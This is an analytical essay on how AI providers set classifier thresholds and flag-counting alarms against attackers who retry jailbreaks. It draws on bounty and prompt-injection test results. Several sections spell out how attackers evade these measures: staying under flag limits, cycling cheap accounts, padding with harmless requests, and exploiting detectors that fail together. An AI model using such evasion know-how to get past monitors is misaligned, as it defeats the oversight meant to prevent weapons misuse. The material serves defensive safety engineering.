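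The trade-off also appeared when researchers tested two later detectors using up to a million ordinary pictures. Whenever they adjusted the threshold to catch more related queries, they got more false alarms. Larger variations were harder to catch but gave the attacker less accurate information about how to change his picture, so escaping the detector this way slows him down.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, draws on 2026 work at the UK's AI Security Institute and recommends that language model providers supplement checks on single interactions with monitoring across many of them. Anthropic does this when it searches for accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, though the cases it has described mostly involve companies copying its models. An alarm that detects similar texts would have to allow for honest users who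 revise one paragraph 50 times, so it would probably work best combined with a count of classifier flags.

### Estimating how much traffic is an attack

None of these alarms works against guessing in breadth, because it leaves only one failure on each account. But it still raises the service's total number of failures, and Herley and Schechter show how a large login service can use this total to estimate what share of its traffic comes from guessers.

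Their method relies on the fact that millions of honest people, acting independently, mistype or forget their passwords at a nearly constant rate. If honest logins fail with probability *p*, there are *c* = *p*/(1 − *p*) honest failures for every successful login (*c* here is a ratio and not the attempt cost). Guessers add many failures but hardly any successes. Any failures beyond the expected number must therefore come from them:

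attack failures ≈ all failures − *c* × successful logins

Suppose honest people fail 7% of their logins, so *c* is 0.075. On a day with 10 million successful logins and 1.5 million failures, about 750,000 of the failures are honest. The other 750,000 are guesses, which make up 6.5% of all login attempts.

The service still needs to estimate *c*, although its traffic always includes attacks. Herley and Schechter suggest dividing the traffic into large groups, by account, network address or browser version. Attackers rarely know every account or use every browser, so some groups are probably free of attacks. Guesses can only raise the ratio of failures to successes, so the group with the lowest ratio gives the best estimate. If the service groups accounts by how often they failed on one day, it has to measure the ratio on other days, because the lowest group may have had few failures that day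 by chance.

This estimate supplies the base rate that an alarm needs. In an example with invented numbers, the attacker's guesses make up 25% of all traffic, but he knows only 80% of the accounts. If a login to an account in one of the attacked groups fails with one of the 100 most common passwords, there is a 98.8% chance that it was the attacker. The same failure in a group he doesn't know always comes from a legitimate user.

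The method also tolerates errors in the estimated failure rate of honest users. In one calculation, Herley and Schechter assumed that the service estimated this rate at 8.26% when it was actually 7%. The estimated share of attacks was still very accurate when guesses made up about 10% of traffic or more. When the method gets the share of attacks wrong, it underestimates it.

But the method needs millions of users, because random variation would hide the attacks on a small site. Phone users mistype about twice as often as the average user, so the service has to treat phones and computers separately. The method doesn't detect attackers who log in with stolen passwords, because they succeed too often. Herley and Schechter didn't test it on real logs, and the results would be hard to check, since even a human reviewer usually can't tell whether a failed login came from the account's owner.

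An AI service could compare its daily flags with the usual number in the same way, but it would notice only large attacks. With 10 million harmless requests a day, it expects 5,000 false flags. An attacker who spreads 199 flags over 199 accounts raises the total by 4%, and a news story that makes people ask about poisons could easily raise it as much.

### How attackers can respond

An attacker who knows about these alarms can stop before he sets one off, wait until the provider no longer counts his flags, move to another account or hide his attempts among harmless requests. The table shows what each option costs for one success at *m* = 0.5%, when five flags in a month close an account. It assumes $5 per account and one cent per request, and leaves out the $2 for the attempts themselves.

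| Response | Average price of one success |
|---|---|
| Let the provider close each account | About 40 accounts, or $200 |
| Stop at four flags a month on one account | About 50 months |
| Stop at four flags a month on 50 accounts | $250 once, for about one success every month |
| Send 2,000 harmless requests for every flag | About 400,000 requests, or $4,000 |

Stopping early is cheap for an attacker with many accounts, because he never loses any of them. At 26 cents per account, his 50 accounts would cost $13, and after two months he has spent less than an attacker who lets the provider close his accounts. Stopping early works only as long as the provider cannot link the accounts, since 200 flags in a month on linked accounts would stand out immediately.

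Counting flags over a year instead of a month makes waiting much less attractive to an attacker. The average customer gets 12 false flags a year, and an alarm at 23 flags would affect only about 0.3% of honest customers. An attacker with one account could then collect 22 flags a year instead of 48 without setting off the alarm, and one success would take about nine years. The provider should also keep the monthly limit, because otherwise the attacker could use all 22 flags at once. The provider would have to store information about every customer for longer, but it can keep a count of flags without keeping the requests.

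An attacker who hides among harmless requests can evade some alarms more easily than others. On the CUSUM chart described above, flags more than 91 requests apart never add up. The provider can run a second chart, tuned to detect accounts with a flag rate of 0.5%. On this chart, flags up to about 510 requests apart add up, though an alarm takes at least six of them. To look entirely like an honest customer, the attacker has to match the honest flag rate *f*, which takes about 1/*f* requests for every flag. One success then takes roughly 1/(*m* × *f*) requests. If the provider halves *f* without missing more attacks, the attacker needs twice as many requests, and fewer honest requests are flagged.

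These alarms do very little against many unconnected people who each try a few times. If 1,000 people make four attempts each with a miss probability of *m* = 0.5%, about 20 attempts get through on average, and nobody reaches five flags. Only a lower miss probability would reduce the number of attempts that get through.

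## Choosing and testing a threshold when attackers can retry

A provider that knows roughly how many attempts an attacker can make can work out how low the miss probability has to be. It first decides which harm it wants to prevent. Then it estimates the attempt budget *n* and chooses *e*, the highest chance of even one success that it will accept. Since the chance of at least one success can't exceed the average number of successes, *n* × *m*, the provider is safe if:

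required *m* ≈ *e*/*n*

This holds even if the attempts influence each other, as long as *m* is the average over the attempts the attacker makes. An attacker who learns from verdicts raises that average, so the provider has to measure *m* against guided retries as well as blind ones.

### Working back from the harm

Suppose an attacker wants one detailed answer about a chemical weapon and has $1,000 and a month. The service closes an account after five flags in a month, a new account costs $5, and each request costs one cent. Each flagged attempt costs him about $1.01, so he can make about 1,000 attempts. If the provider accepts a 1% chance that he succeeds, the miss rate *m* must be no higher than 0.001%, or one miss in 100,000. A classifier with *m* = 0.5% is at 500 times that limit and would give the attacker a 99% chance of success.

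The attempt budget is often the least certain number in this calculation. If new accounts cost only 26 cents, the same $1,000 pays for about 16,000 attempts. An attacker with a year could stop at four flags per account each month and make almost 9,000 attempts without losing any of his $5 accounts. If ten such attackers try in a year and the provider wants the 1% to cover all of them, the required *m* falls to a tenth of its previous value.

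The provider can lower *m*, or reduce *n* by changing the flag allowance *s* or making accounts harder to replace. The table shows how much each change to *n* would relax the requirement.

| Change | Attempts he can make | Required *m* | Main burden on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.001% | No new burden |
| Close accounts at the first flag | 200 | 0.005% | Most customers lose an account within a month |
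| Raise the replacement cost to $50 | 100 | 0.01% | Everyone pays a deposit or passes a check |
| Limit each attacker to two verified accounts | 10 | 0.1% | People without documents cannot join |

A service that receives 10 million requests a day has about 150,000 customers if each sends 2,000 requests a month. Closing accounts at the first flag would wrongly close about 95,000 accounts in the first month. An identity check that 3% of customers cannot or will not pass would lose 4,500 customers once, and it would reduce the attacker's budget far more.

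Even with the identity check, the classifier misses five times as many attacks as it should. The provider could lower the threshold to cut *m* to a fifth, but suppose this makes *f* ten times higher, as in the first threshold example. The service would then wrongly refuse another 45,000 requests a day. The average customer would get ten false flags a month instead of one, so the provider would have to raise the allowance from five flags to about 20. With two accounts, the attacker could then make 40 attempts instead of ten, so his chance of success would fall only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

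Without the identity check, changing the threshold would not be enough. After three such cuts, the detector would flag half of all harmless requests, and *m* would still be four times too high. The cheapest solution in this example is probably to combine the identity check with a better detector that reaches *m* = 0.1% without more false alarms.

### Harms that need several answers

The attacker in this example needs only one miss, but other harms require many misses. A spammer has to get thousands of messages through to earn anything, and someone with little training who wants to build a weapon may need answers to a long series of questions.

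If *m* is 5%, an attacker who needs eight answers has to make 160 attempts on average, and about 152 of them are flagged. An attacker who needs only one answer makes 20 attempts on average, of which 19 are flagged. If an account closes at the fifth flag, the chance of getting at least one answer from it is 23%, but the chance of getting all eight is about one in 60 million. The attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts, but 152 flags would close about 30 of them. At $5 per account that is only about $150, so the limit protects well only if accounts are expensive or the provider can link them.

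A provider can tolerate a much higher *m* if the harm requires eight misses rather than one. An attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has a 1% chance of getting eight answers at *m* = 0.29%. To limit the chance of even one answer to 1%, *m* would have to be almost 300 times lower.

This advantage disappears if he finds a bypass that works every time. He gets about 19 flags while searching for it and none while getting the other seven answers. If the bypass works half the time, he gets about seven more flags. The provider therefore has to treat the discovery of a reusable bypass as a harm that a single miss can cause, especially since the attacker can share it.

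### A classifier designed against reusable bypasses

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., January 2026) mainly to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a bypass that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and testers got past them by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or getting the model to disguise its answer. The new system judges each answer together with the request.

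The system screens exchanges in two stages. A probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, a small language model. The system then uses a weighted average of both scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can have a low threshold because the exchanges it flags are checked again before any refusal. Of 10 million exchanges a day, about 550,000 would go to the second classifier and the system would refuse about 5,000, or 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. But an attack that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the second classifier.

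Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 for bypasses that would get the system to answer eight questions about such weapons. A bypass counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards. The table compares four versions of the system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Per 100,000 attempts | Bypasses that answered all eight |
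|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours to find. A single discovery is weak evidence that this version is better than the others, because testers would have found one bypass or none about 12% of the time even if its true bypass rate were the same as the first system's.

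The zeros in the last column don't rule out universal jailbreaks, either. Experts outside the bounty programme found some that worked against the two-stage version without a probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Bypasses can also make the answers less useful. One technique reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests that other techniques might lower the score less.

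The test may also overstate the risk from attackers whose flags have consequences. Cunningham and colleagues counted requests only from testers who had more than 5% of them refused, 100 times the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. At the testers' average pace, 30 hours comes to about 3,400 requests, and 5% of those is 170 flags. An alarm that counts flags would go off long before the attacker found a bypass. But if accounts cost $5 each and close after five flags, replacing them would cost the attacker only about $170.

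### When two layers fail together

Providers often use several detectors so that one can catch what another misses. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. In general:

*m* of both = *m* of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

Suppose each of two detectors misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 41% of attacks that use a certain disguise, and one attack in ten uses it. Each detector then misses 5% of attacks overall, and multiplying the two rates predicts that 0.25% of attacks will get past both. But both detectors miss 16.8% of the disguised attacks (41% of 41%), so 1.7% of all attacks get through, almost seven times the prediction. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time, and each attempt will then have a 16.8% chance of getting past both detectors.

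Adding a second detector can also increase false alarms if either detector can refuse a request on its own. The provider may then have to raise both thresholds to compensate. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the second detector can instead correct some of the first one's false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the classifiers' errors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests. The two separate language-model classifiers' scores were more closely related to each other than the probe's scores were to the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no extra computing. The researchers chose the best weights for combining scores on the same data they used for testing, which can inflate results, but equal weights did almost as well.

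Anthropic uses a different two-layer defense, called auto mode, against prompt injection in web browsers. Probes check what the AI agent reads, as in the coding tests, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic tested auto mode in 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, for a total of 1,290 attempts. The results below are for models that could reason at length.

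| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios breached without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, whether or not the model reasoned at length. The Decoder described this as a possible solution to prompt injection in browsers, but noted that the result depends on auto mode and that OpenAI said in December the problem may never be fully solved.

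Only about 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, which is too few to tell us much about how well the safeguards work. Attacks on the weaker models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, succeeded about 790 times without safeguards and once with auto mode, so the safeguards missed roughly 0.13% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If they missed the same share of attacks that fool Opus 5, an attempt against the whole system would succeed about 0.005% of the time.

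That estimate assumes that attacks that succeed against Opus 5 are no more likely than other attacks to evade the safeguards. Anthropic says the two layers in auto mode fail independently, but outsiders can't check this because it reports no browser results for each layer alone. The layers examine different things, which makes shared errors less likely. But an attacker could still look for an instruction that the probes don't flag and that leads to an action the classifier doesn't flag.

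### What zero successes leave open

A test without a single success doesn't show that *m* is zero. If every attempt has the same chance *m* and the attempts are independent, all *N* attempts in a test fail with probability (1 − *m*)^*N*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which this probability is 5%:

upper limit for *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

For the 1,290 attempts in the browser test, the limit is about 0.23%. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. The weaker models' results suggest that the true rate may be far lower, but the test of Opus 5 does not rule out 0.23%.

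The same formula gives the required test size. To support *m* = 0.1%, a provider needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. To support the 0.001% in the first example, it needs about 300,000, which is more than all the attempts made against the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. Reducing *n* therefore makes the required *m* easier to prove as well as easier to reach.

Attempts in real tests are rarely independent. In the browser test, ten attempts at one scenario may all fail for the same reason. If each scenario counted as only one attempt, *N* would be 129 and the limit would rise to 2.3%. Weaknesses can also be confined to a few scenarios that the test may not include.

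Many attempts can also be versions of one idea. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attack tools. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks on a small model, and the other found 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11.

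The researchers think that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies but few new ideas. The same pattern appeared in three of their four setups, but they used only 40 tasks and had chosen ones that simple attacks could already break. If a provider's test has the same fault, thousands of failed attempts may be evidence only that the classifier stops a few kinds of attack. The provider should count how many different techniques the testers used, and treat *N* as much smaller when most attempts are rewordings.

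### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

For some harms, the number of attempts matters less than how long an attacker needs to collect enough answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use the time testers take to collect answers to estimate the risk of releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

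Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get them answered in any order, and the developer records how many each tester has completed after a given time. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds the time needed to replace the account to their total. It doesn't actually ban them, because they would then spend much of the test replacing accounts. A separate team measures the replacement time by trying to get past the identity checks. In the eight-answer example, the attacker uses up about 30 accounts, so the developer would add 60 hours if each replacement took two hours.

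The next step is to calculate how much longer an attacker would need with the safeguards in place:

time with safeguards = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, *Q* is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time he spends getting past the safeguards. The model assumes that he is then as likely to cause harm as he would have been after *r*/*Q* days without them.

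Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers, can get three a day, and then has a 10% chance of causing harm. He needs 30 days without safeguards, or 90 days if getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days. If 100 people start each year, and 60 of them would persist for 30 days but only ten for 90 days, the safeguards reduce the average number of successes from six a year to one. The developer multiplies the average number of successes by the average damage per success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model.

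Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. If a program makes the attempts overnight, 60 days of testing may take very little of the attacker's own time, so the testers should have the same tools. The model also assumes that attackers try at a steady rate, succeed or fail independently, and make the same requests as they would without safeguards. A published universal jailbreak could make several of these assumptions false at once.

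The researchers therefore simulate what happens if such a jailbreak appears after release. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. The argument works only because the harm in their example takes weeks of work. They acknowledge that it is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

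They also recommend testing continuously after release, since many more people will then be looking for bypasses. The developer would let testers search the internet and black markets for bypasses that others have found, as a real attacker could, and would keep paying people who report bypasses.

### How many attempts a test should allow

Developers and their critics disagree about how many attempts testers should get. Anthropic considers its own tests generous to the attacker, since real attackers know less about the target and risk being detected. On this view, a test with 200 attempts per scenario overstates the danger. In the example with two verified accounts and five flags each, the attacker has only ten attempts, so a ten-attempt test would be about right.

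The argument is weaker when the attacker isn't the provider's customer. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page makes a new attempt every time a customer's agent reads it, and any flags count against the customers' accounts. If 10,000 agents read the page, an *m* of 0.23% would give about 23 successes on average, and an *m* of 0.005% would give 0.5. The provider can limit this by counting flags per page as well as per account, and blocking the page for all its customers.

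Critics reply that short tests miss what a persistent attacker can do. In the Gray Swan benchmark reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 withstood most single attacks but usually failed within 100 attempts. In the newer study by the three universities, standard attacks on small models trained with a new method succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public set of tasks. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Those tasks were easier to attack, so persistence explains only part of the difference.

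The number of attempts also varies between Anthropic's own tests. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment, and improved safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Opus 5 browser test allowed ten attempts. When Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards against hacking requests, its automated attacker could make 400 calls per task and learn which ones the safeguards had blocked. Gray Swan's attacker made 150 attempts at each example task without completing any of the tasks. For any one task, that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 2% per attempt.

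Both sides are partly right, because the attempt budget depends on the service. If a provider can hold attackers to ten attempts, it learns little from their success rate after 200. But 200 attempts are too few for a test if attackers can buy 1,000 for $1,000. The most useful test lets attackers learn from verdicts, continues at least as far as the estimated *n*, and reports how many scenarios they have breached after each number of attempts. It should also record the flags, so that the provider can calculate how many accounts each success would have used up. If account prices fall or the provider relaxes its limits, it can then read the new risk from the same results, or extend the test if it stopped too early.
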